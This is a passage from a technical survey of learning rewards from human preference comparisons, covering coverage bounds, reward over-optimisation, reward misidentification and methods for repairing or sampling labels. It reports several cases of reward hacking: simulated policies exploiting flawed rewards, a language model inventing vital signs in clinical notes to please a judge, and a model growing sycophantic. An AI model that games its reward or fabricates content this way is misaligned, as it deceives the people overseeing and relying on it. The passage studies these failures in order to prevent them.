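Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the training data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of policy $\pi$'s own steps spent there. The coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is

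$$C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

It equals 1 when the policy behaves exactly as in the data. It grows as the policy spends more time on things that are rare there, and it is infinite if the policy does anything the data never contain. If $m$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the reward error on $\pi$ to $H\sqrt{C(\pi)\,m}$. With exact optimisation, the gap is then at most

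$$H\left(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\right)\sqrt{m}.$$

With 50 steps and a typical error of 0.01 ($m=0.0001$), the limit is 1 if both coefficients are 1, as before. If the trained policy's coefficient is 100, the limit rises to 5.5, even though the reward fits the data equally well. In practice the guarantee is weaker still. Comparisons constrain only the differences between whole segments, and a small error in those differences does not ensure a small error at each step.

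Much of the theory concerns contextual bandits, problems in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the coverage coefficient as the average, over situations, of one divided by that action's share of the data. If the policy's action makes up 1% of the data in every situation, the coefficient is 100.

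### One rare action

Suppose the arm makes a single choice among many actions. One of them, slamming the drawer, makes up 0.1% of the training data. Its true reward is 0, but its learned reward is 1. Every other action has a true reward of 0.9, which the network has learned exactly.

The mean squared error is $0.001\times1^2$, or 0.001. The trained policy always slams the drawer and earns 0, while any other choice would earn 0.9. In the three-part split, the reward error on the best policy is 0, the optimisation error is −0.1 and the reward error on the trained policy is 1. The coverage coefficient of slamming is 1,000, so the bound on the overrating is $\sqrt{1000\times0.001}$, or 1, which equals the actual overrating.

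If the same mean squared error were spread evenly across all actions, each learned reward would be wrong by about 0.03 and the gap could not exceed 0.063. This harmless reward would have the same average error as the one that teaches the arm to slam the drawer, so we could not tell them apart by average error alone. Testing on fresh comparisons would also reveal little, because only about 0.2% of random pairs from the same data include the rare action.

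Collecting more data of the same kind helps only slowly. Even among 1,000 randomly chosen actions, there is a 37% chance that slamming the drawer never appears. PEBBLE keeps collecting comparisons during training, which avoids much of this problem because a policy that always slams the drawer will soon fill the clips with slamming. Rare actions are therefore most serious as a problem when the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, or when training continues long after the last comparison is collected.

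### What no algorithm can avoid

A better algorithm might seem able to get around poor coverage. Lee, Kim and colleagues prove that there is a limit to this. They construct a family of contextual bandits in which the coverage coefficients are at most $C$, and show that for any learning algorithm, some true reward in the family gives an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt C}{48}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\right).$$

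Here $\varepsilon$ is the misspecification error, the mean squared error of the best candidate reward function. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates and $N$ is the number of labelled actions. The term with $N$ comes from sampling, and quadrupling the number of labels halves it. The term with $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $N$. It arises when the candidates do not include the true reward, and poor coverage magnifies it.

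The bound holds even for algorithms that choose a policy without fitting any of the candidate rewards, but it is small. The theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most $R_{\max}^2/32C$ and $N$ is at least $C\log_2|\mathcal F|$, and under those conditions the lower bound on regret is never more than about 2.5% of the largest reward. The theorem is useful because it shows how regret grows as coverage worsens, since the known upper bounds grow in the same way. Because the constructed problems can gain new situations as $N$ increases, the theorem does not prove that regret stays above zero on one fixed problem as labels accumulate, which is the "asymptotic" question for a robot. Its setting is also far from robot trajectories, because each episode has one decision and the labels are numerical rewards.

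Lee, Kim and colleagues also give an example in which the reward that fits better trains the worse policy, even though the data cover every action well. Their numbers can be applied to the drawer. The arm can pull or push, and the block starts near the drawer or far from it, equally often. Pulling always earns 1/8 more reward than pushing, and a near start adds 3/4 whichever action the arm takes. In the data, the arm pushes three times out of four after a near start and pulls three times out of four after a far one.

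The two candidate reward functions ignore where the block starts. The first gives pulling 1/8 and pushing 0, which is the right difference, but its mean squared error is 0.28. The second gives each action its average observed reward, 0.31 for pulling and 0.56 for pushing, and its error is only 0.11. Ordinary regression selects the second function because its error is smaller, so the resulting policy always pushes, even though pulling is better. Collecting more data makes regression more certain to select the wrong function.

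Fitting the differences between actions taken from the same state removes the 3/4 and leads to the correct policy. This is an argument for comparisons, but it applies only when both options start from the same state. In most robot experiments the teacher compares clips that begin in different states, so the advantage of a good starting state does not cancel out.

### Why the most likely reward can mislead

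Minimising Section 1's cross-entropy loss selects the reward that makes the teacher's answers most likely. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a policy that maximises this reward can fail however much data the reward is fitted to. In some contextual bandits, the expected gap is at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons above one, even when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

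Suppose the true reward is 1 for pulling the drawer, 0.5 for hovering and 0 for slamming. The teacher compares pulling with hovering thousands of times, but compares slamming with pulling only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the teacher prefers slamming in that one comparison. If that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted reward for slamming rises, because no other comparison involves slamming. The fit therefore gives slamming the highest value the method allows, and the policy always slams. Averaged over the teacher's possible answers, the policy earns about 0.27 less true reward than one that always pulls, and more comparisons of pulling with hovering do not reduce this gap.

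Zhu and colleagues also show that the fitted reward converges to the true one. The two results are compatible because the convergence result weights each error by how often the relevant comparison appears in the data. A comparison that appears once out of $n$ gets a weight of $1/n$, so a large error on slamming has almost no effect on the measured accuracy when $n$ is large.

Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the value of actions that are rare in the data. Under a coverage assumption, the gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, on the same problems where simple maximisation fails. The version that Lee, Kim and colleagues analyse chooses the policy with the highest value of

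$$\text{average learned reward}-\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi)-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a limit on the typical error of the learned reward. In the rare-action example, $\gamma$ is about 0.032. Slamming has a learned reward of 1 and a penalty of almost exactly 1, which leaves nothing. A correct action that makes up a quarter of the data has a learned reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.055, so the pessimistic policy chooses it.

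Pessimism guarantees regret of at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C(\pi^*)-1}$, so the data need to cover only the best policy. The guarantee for simple maximisation requires good coverage of every action that some candidate reward would rank highest.

Pessimism lowers the policy's reward when the rare action is the best one. If slamming really earned 1, the pessimistic policy would still avoid it and lose 0.1. Pessimism also requires the probability of each action in the data and a value of $\gamma$, and nobody has a reliable $\gamma$ for a reward network trained on robot clips. Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularisation during policy training can serve as a practical substitute. An example is the penalty OpenAI used when training its language model InstructGPT, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

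### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when a language model policy does move far. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, optimised policies against a separate proxy reward model, and measured the results with the gold one. The gold model served as the hidden true reward, so the design is the same as in the robot experiments with scripted teachers.

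They measured distance from the initial policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every output with equal probability and grows as their choices differ. As the policy moved away, the gold score first rose and then fell. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates it, is

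$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20 and falls back to zero at about 148. For any values of the constants, the gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. This curve lacks the plateau that one would expect from training on a fixed reward.

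Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence to improve and to over-optimise, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from optimisation, but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. In this experiment, the penalty therefore worked no better than stopping early, which weakens the case for using it as a form of pessimism.

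The 2024 follow-up also found over-optimisation in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score, and the same curve fitted them with half the error of a quadratic one.

The rare action shows the mechanism in miniature. Suppose the arm samples $n$ actions in the proportions found in the data and takes the one with the highest learned reward:

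| Actions sampled | Chance of slamming | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.963 | 0.331 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The learned reward improves with each row of the table, while the true reward collapses. The true reward does not rise at first because all the other actions are equally good.

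In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a soft version of best-of-N that picks each sampled output with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. They find that softening reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor. With $\beta=10$ and 1,000 sampled actions of which one is slamming, the chance of choosing slamming is 0.3%. But the chance would be 98% if the learned reward for slamming were 2, so the protection depends on the size of the error.

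It remains unclear how far these curves apply to robots. A language model starts from a competent policy that is worth staying close to, whereas PEBBLE's agents start from scratch and must change completely to succeed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that earlier work often takes the proxy as given and does not examine how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues' curve describes optimisation against a fixed proxy, so it is not evidence about a method that keeps collecting preferences during training.

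### When the reward fits the wrong feature

Errors can also come from a pattern across the clips, unlike the isolated error on slamming. If every successful clip also shows the gripper on the left of the table, a network can fit the comparisons by rewarding the position of either the block or the gripper. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this kind of failure reward misidentification. They say it is made worse by distracting features that do not cause the preference, errors in the teacher's answers, and states that the learner can only partly observe.

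They found that optimising a misidentified reward generally drove the policy away from the reward's training data, towards behaviour with high learned reward and low true reward. Before the policy is trained, success and gripper position occur together, so a reward based on gripper position appears correct. A policy that moves the gripper to the left and ignores the block breaks this link, but the comparisons did not include such behaviour. Misidentification therefore combines low average error with poor coverage, which is risky according to the bounds above.

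The same confusion can arise without preferences. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. A policy trained on the true reward can therefore also learn the wrong goal, although the true reward would correct it in any training level where the coin was elsewhere.

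### Repairing a reward that someone has written

One reply is to aim the comparisons at the errors that training exploits. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function written by a person and use preferences only to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, which may be mediocre. It repeats four steps:

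1. It trains a policy on the written reward plus the current correction.
2. It runs this policy and the reference policy.
3. The teacher compares whole trajectories from one with whole trajectories from the other.
4. It refits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

If the trained policy exploits a flaw in the reward, known as reward hacking, comparing it with the reference policy reveals this. The loss also encourages small, specific corrections. It keeps the correction close to zero where the written reward already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. This suits written rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking.

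They tested PBRR on four simulated problems with known flaws in the written reward:

| Problem | Steps per episode | What a policy does under the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | 192 | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Insulin for diabetes | 5,760 | Sacrifices the patient's health to reduce costs |
| Motorway traffic | 300 | Blocks the slip road so that other cars cannot join |
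| Watering tomatoes | 100 | Visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

A scripted teacher answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, and each result is an average over three runs. Scores run from 0 for the reference policy to 1 for an oracle policy trained with PPO on the true reward. PBRR outperformed the reference policy on all four problems, and it matched or outperformed every other preference-based method within the label budgets tried. After two corrections, it was well ahead on every problem except traffic, where it was level with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method.

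The results for that older method support the objection. It collected comparisons during training, and the experimenters also gave it clips from the reference policy to start with. Its performance could still oscillate or get worse as labels accumulated, since a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy. Collecting more comparisons during training is therefore not always enough.

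PBRR's theoretical guarantees are narrower than its experimental results. A variant that also explores where its uncertainty is greatest has a total regret over $T$ rounds that grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. This bound requires the return to be a weighted sum of known trajectory features, and it does not cover the version used in the experiments. For that version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove only that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Even this proof assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes and judges each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones.

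They also trained new policies for longer on the finished rewards. Performance held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic problems but eventually deteriorated on the insulin problem. The repaired reward still contained errors that a policy could exploit with more training. In practice, a person would also struggle to compare two insulin records of 5,760 steps each.

### Choosing labels for coverage

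The other reply changes which behaviour gets labelled before optimisation begins. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider training a language model with a cheap judge, usually another language model, in place of an expensive expert. The expert labels a few outputs, the experimenters use these labels to correct the judge, and the language model then trains on the corrected judge.

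Their first theorem compares the resulting model with one trained on the expert's reward, which makes it a bound on the gap to an oracle policy. Write $h$ for the expert's reward, $r$ for the corrected judge and $\rho$ for the distribution of the labelled outputs. The gap is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\times(\text{coverage factor})\times\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r).$$

It includes the penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes against that penalty. The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining error on the labelled outputs. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a model that training might produce to its probability under $\rho$. In the drawer example, labelling actions in their original proportions allows a factor of up to 1,000. If slamming made up half of the labelled actions, its ratio could not exceed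 2.

Nobody knows in advance which model training will produce, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both the expert's reward and the corrected judge lie within a certain distance of the original judge. For each output, they find the highest probability that a model trained on any such reward could assign to it. They then scale these values to add up to 1. The resulting "envelope" distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. To sample from it, they train a model on the original judge and keep its less probable outputs more often than its more probable ones.

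They calculate the saving for a simplified problem in which the judge overrates $K$ bad outputs, whose total probability under the original model is $\epsilon$. Removing the errors takes on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels when the samples come from the original model, and $K\log K$ with envelope sampling. No other sampling distribution can do substantially better than envelope sampling.

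An experiment on sycophancy comes close to this calculation. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising it for the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labelled samples from the original model still left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope samples brought it down to 2.1%. Covering all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

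The second experiment was more realistic. A model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored them for completeness. Since the judge rewarded recorded vital signs, the model could gain by inventing them. The experimenters used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained the model for up to 128 updates:

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
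|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but training improved quality by only 0.007 over the original model. The quality score came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than physicians.

The method assumes that the judge is close to the truth, which usually cannot be checked. If this assumption fails, the envelope may miss outputs that the true reward would favour. The method would also be harder to apply to the arm and the drawer, because envelope sampling needs the probability of each complete output. A language model gives that probability directly, but the probability of a robot's trajectory also depends on how the drawer and the block respond, so it cannot be computed from the policy alone.

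## The case that comparisons measure something other than the oracle's reward

The errors in the last section came from missing comparisons, so better-chosen labels could correct them. Other errors would remain even if a teacher compared every possible pair of clips any number of times. The answers may fit several rewards that have different best policies, or the teacher may judge clips by something other than their summed reward.

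### What unlimited comparisons leave open

The block-throwing example in Section 1 showed that a teacher's ranking can be free of errors and still not determine the best choice. Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues rests on the same argument. Suppose the block ends up in the drawer (outcome A, worth 1), still in the gripper (B, worth $b$, between 0 and 1) or on the floor (C, worth 0). The arm can keep holding the block, which gives B for certain, or throw it, which gives an even chance of A or C.

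| | $b=0.6$ | $b=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free teacher's ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Value of holding | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average value of throwing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best choice | Hold | Throw |

A learner who knows only that $b$ lies between 0 and 1 can limit the loss by tossing a coin to choose between holding and throwing. Even then, the average loss approaches 0.25, a quarter of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, as $b$ gets close to 0 or 1.

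A reward network still has to give B some value. When the answers contain no errors, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the fitted differences grow, so they stop growing only because of regularisation or the end of training. If the teacher compared A with B as often as B with C, the fitted value of B will be about halfway between those of A and C, whatever $b$ is. If the teacher compared A with B more often, the fitted value of B will be lower. The arm's choice then depends on how often the program asked each question.

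A teacher's mistakes also reveal how far apart two outcomes are, but only to a learner who knows the link function. Lemma 2 of the same paper covers the case of an unknown link function. Suppose the teacher prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 90.3% of the time. If B is worth 0, two explanations fit these figures:

| Link function | Value of A | Value of C | Throwing is better if it succeeds more than |
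|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the Bradley-Terry model | 0.847 | −1.386 | 62% of the time |
| Straight line that becomes about half as steep beyond a difference of 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 60% of the time |

If throws succeed 61% of the time, the arm should hold the block under the first explanation and throw it under the second. (The printed proof reverses the odds, which makes holding better under both explanations, so the example here swaps them.) The wrong choice loses only about 1% of the difference between A and C. The lemma proves that an unknown link function can leave a permanent gap, but its example gives no reason to expect a large one.

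### Why error-free teachers can still succeed

Lemma 3 relies on actions having random outcomes, which may be why PEBBLE could match SAC when its teacher made no errors. In a physics simulator, the same action in the same state normally leads to the same next state, so a fixed sequence of actions from a given start produces a single trajectory. The learner then only has to find the best trajectory, and a ranking of trajectories is enough to identify it.

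Wang and colleagues make a related point about the von Neumann winner, a policy (possibly randomised) that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. If the preferences come from a reward and the environment is deterministic, this policy is also optimal. In a random environment, the two can differ. If throws succeeded 60% of the time, an error-free teacher would prefer the result of throwing in 60% of comparisons with holding, so throwing would be the von Neumann winner. But if $b$ were 0.9, holding would be the better policy, because it would earn 0.9 while throwing would earn 0.6 on average.

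Comparing clips of several steps can also help locate $b$. Suppose A, B and C are situations that earn their reward at every step, instead of final outcomes. A clip with five steps of A and five of C totals 5, and one with ten steps of B totals $10b$, so a single error-free answer shows whether $b$ is above 0.5. Comparisons with other mixtures of A and C can locate $b$ to within 0.1. Knox and colleagues' counterexamples prove that some ambiguity remains at any fixed length, but in this example it shrinks as the clips get longer. The lottery is a more serious problem when the results of an action are uncertain and the teacher compares only final outcomes.

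People's preferences may not come from any reward at all. Wang and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which people's choices were intransitive, meaning that someone might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, so an oracle policy has nothing to maximise. No policy is optimal in the usual sense, but the von Neumann winner still exists. When preferences depend only on how an episode ends, two copies of a suitable learning algorithm can find an approximate winner by competing, each earning reward when the teacher prefers its result.

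### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Suppose a gripper moves on a grid and earns −1 per step until it reaches the drawer handle, which is five steps away. In one clip it moves two steps towards the handle, and in another it moves two steps away. Each clip's rewards sum to −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a teacher will choose each half the time, although nearly anyone would prefer the first. A scripted teacher that uses the reward has to label such pairs as ties. Christiano and colleagues report that ties were fairly common in Atari games with infrequent rewards, where neither clip earned anything.

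In 2022 Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones. Write $V^*(s)$ for the best expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage function is

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of $-A^*(s,a)$ over its steps, and the regret preference model puts the summed advantages into the logistic function in place of the summed rewards.

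Moving towards the handle has an advantage of 0. Moving away has an advantage of −2, because the gripper wastes one step and needs another to return. The regrets of the two clips are therefore 0 and 4, and the model predicts that the teacher will prefer the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%.

The regret model also handles the lottery example. If $b=0.4$, throwing the block is the right decision, so a teacher who judges by regret prefers a clip of a throw to a clip of holding, even when the throw misses. If $b=0.6$, the same teacher prefers holding. The teacher's answers therefore distinguish the two cases without any errors. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable in general, so unlimited comparisons determine a reward with the same best policies as the true one, even when the teacher never makes a mistake.

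The drawback is that the teacher has to know more. Judging the throw requires knowing how likely it is to succeed, and judging the gripper's path requires knowing how the best policy would continue. If a person overestimates the arm's agility, their answers will suit a more agile arm.

The evidence that people judge this way comes mainly from one grid world where an agent makes deliveries. Summarising those earlier results in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) report that the regret model assigned the human answers a higher probability than the summed-reward model did, and needed fewer labels. A person can often see the best route at a glance in such a simple world, but may not be able to see the best movement for a robot arm with many joints.

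The instructions given to raters also affect what comparisons measure. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it, which pushes people towards judging by summed reward. But their guidance for the reaching arm said that staying at an intermediate distance from the target was better than being near for a while and far for a while. A reward that falls in proportion to distance would rate two such clips equally if their average distances were equal. So even carefully instructed raters may not judge clips by summed reward.

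### What happens when a program treats advantage as reward

The Bradley-Terry fit finds the function whose sum over the steps of a clip best predicts the teacher's answers. That function is the reward, up to a constant, if the teacher judges by summed reward, and the optimal advantage if the teacher judges by regret. The program runs the same calculation in both cases and treats the result as a reward.

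With an exact advantage function, this mistake leaves the set of best policies the same as under the true reward, as Knox and colleagues prove. The highest reward available in every state is 0, so the highest return from any state is also 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action can achieve it. How heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards does not matter either, because taking the best action at each step already maximizes the return.

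The trouble starts when the fitted function is too high or too low, which comparisons between clips of equal length cannot correct. In the grid example, the gripper can also hover, which wastes one step and so has an advantage of −1:

| Fitted function | Towards the handle | Hover | Away | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 0 | −1 | −2 | Go to the handle |
| 1.2 too high | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Never finish |
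| 0.5 too low | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | Go to the handle |

In the second row, the gripper gains 0.2 for every step it hovers, and it can hover for ever. The error in the third row does no harm here because the task is to finish. It would be harmful for a walking robot whose episodes end when it falls, because the robot could stop losing reward by falling over.

Knox and colleagues used this reasoning to make a prediction about loops, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. They predicted that, in a deterministic environment where later rewards count in full, a policy trained on the fitted function will avoid ending the episode if any loop has a positive total and will seek an ending if every loop has a negative total. They tested this in 90 grid worlds by comparing two policies based on the same fitted function. One treated the function as a reward and maximised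 its sum, and the other took the action with the highest value in each state.

The two policies performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, each of which used 10 to 1,000 comparisons. The prediction was right in 73 of those 75, and in the other two both policies were close to optimal. The grids had at most ten cells, so the experiment tests the mechanism more than it measures how often it causes trouble for robots. It also measures only the extra harm from using the fitted advantage as a reward, because both policies fail if the fitted advantage is wrong about which action is best.

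Making all episodes equally long removes an error that is the same in every state, but not one that varies between states. If limited data made the highest learned advantage 0.3 near the edge of the table and 0 elsewhere, the arm would earn extra reward by lingering near the edge. When Knox and colleagues shifted the function so that its maximum was exactly 0 in every state, the difference between the two policies disappeared. They don't recommend this in practice, because the shift could change the best policy if the teacher had been judging by summed reward.

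They suggest a milder remedy that doesn't depend on which model is right. Clips can continue past the end of an episode, with the agent staying in its final state and receiving no reward. In 30 grid worlds, adding such clips moved the maxima closer to 0 but not all the way, and the effect was stronger with more data.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) offers some support from human data. In one of its experiments, people were trained to judge clips by regret. Fitting the summed-reward model to their answers still produced rewards that led to good policies, and the paper suggests that the fit may have recovered the optimal advantage. The third position is therefore weaker than it first appears. People may well judge clips by regret, but a policy trained on the resulting "reward" can still match the oracle policy, as long as errors in the fit do not distort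 the value of continuing.

Developers often train a chat model to maximise the score of its next reply without considering the rest of the conversation, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward. Under the same reinterpretation, the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct.

### Learning the policy without a reward

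If comparisons reveal which actions are best, an algorithm could learn a policy from them and skip the reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, weighted by a constant $\alpha$. In this version the best policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

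The regret model can therefore use the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities instead of the advantage. Without discounting, the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip becomes

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\left[\sum_{\sigma^1}\log\pi(a\mid s)-\sum_{\sigma^2}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]\right)}.$$

The algorithm adjusts the policy to predict the teacher's answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as before, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Suppose $\alpha=1$, each clip shows one action from the same state, and the policy pulls the drawer with probability 0.6 and hovers with probability 0.2. The formula predicts that the teacher will prefer pulling with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the teacher prefers it 90% of the time, fitting raises the policy's ratio of pulling to hovering from 3:1 towards 9:1.

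This also removes the unknown constant. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the advantages cannot all rise by the same amount. Any policy the method learns is optimal for some reward function. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is optimal for the true reward if the method has unlimited comparisons from a teacher whose errors follow the regret model. "Optimal" here includes the bonus for acting unpredictably, so the policy's true return can still be a little below the maximum. The proof also assumes that the learner knows how the teacher discounts later rewards.

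With limited data, many policies predict the answers equally well, and some of them favour actions that no clip contains. This is a form of the coverage problem from the previous section. To counter it, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's sum of log-probabilities by a factor below 1. Raising the probability of the actions in both clips then lowers the loss slightly, which keeps the policy close to actions in the data.

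They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks with a fixed dataset. For each task they trained policies to about 50% success, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut 64-step clips from them. The earlier version of the paper says each episode lasted 250 steps. The scripted teacher judged clips by regret, using value estimates from a SAC policy that succeeded every time, so the method's main assumption held by design.

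The main competing method, P-IQL, fits a reward under the summed-reward model and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains only on recorded data. With one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when both learned from measurements such as positions, and roughly as well when both learned from camera images. With images and a label for every possible pair of clips, it did better on four tasks and tied on one. On images, it also trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

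2,500 clips form about 3.1 million pairs, and to label every pair, even a perfectly consistent person who sorted the clips efficiently would need about 25,000 comparisons. The experiments also compare the method mainly with other ways of learning from preferences or recorded behaviour, so beating P-IQL does not show that it matches an oracle policy trained on the true reward.

Results with human labels were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset on two simulated walking robots from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour. Its scores put a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100:

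| Dataset | Human labels | Contrastive preference learning | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Walker, medium and expert data | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Hopper, replay data | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Walker, replay data | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |

Preference Transformer also fits a reward first. Because there were so few labels, Hejna and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the person's choices and used its predictions to label many more pairs. They suspect the result in the last row is poor because the labels came from one person following a rule planned in advance, which may not resemble regret. If so, even a theoretically sound preference model can do worse than a simpler one when its assumptions about the person are wrong.

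### How a learned reward can beat the true one

Christiano and colleagues got slightly better results with 1,400 scripted labels than with the true reward. This puzzled a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper, who argued that training on the scripted labels should do strictly worse because they came from the true reward. The reviewer was not satisfied with the explanation that the learned reward was smoother, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

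Training on the labels need not be worse than training on the true reward, even though the reviewer is right that the labels contain no extra information about the goal. Two rewards can have the same best policy and still differ in how quickly an algorithm finds it. In the grid example, the true reward is −1 for every move, so the gripper learns whether a move was good only by reaching the handle. The advantage is 0 for a move towards the handle and −2 for a move away, so it shows immediately whether the move was good.

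In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state, doesn't change the best policies under standard conditions. If $\Phi$ is $V^*$ and there is no discounting, a step towards the handle from five steps away earns $-1+(-4)-(-5)=0$, which equals its advantage.

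An error-free scripted teacher does not judge by regret, so the shaping in the 2017 result would need another source. Comparisons constrain only the total reward over a clip, which lasted 1.5 seconds on the robotics tasks, so the network can shift some of the reward to the behaviour that usually comes just before the robot earns it. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it. The true rewards on their robotics tasks already gave feedback on position or speed at every step, which left less for shaping to improve.

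The source is easier to see with human teachers. The instructions for the ant robot made standing upright the first priority, which proved more useful than a similar bonus in the true reward. Five years before Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model, another NeurIPS reviewer suspected that people judge clips by something like value instead of reward, which would shape the learned reward.

Another explanation is that the oracle policy was poorly trained. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues added a bonus for unpredictable actions when they trained on the learned reward, to keep the policy exploring while the reward changed. They also rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1. If the runs on the true reward had neither, these changes could explain a small lead for the policy trained on the learned reward, especially since each average covers only five runs.

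An experimenter can separate the two explanations as follows:

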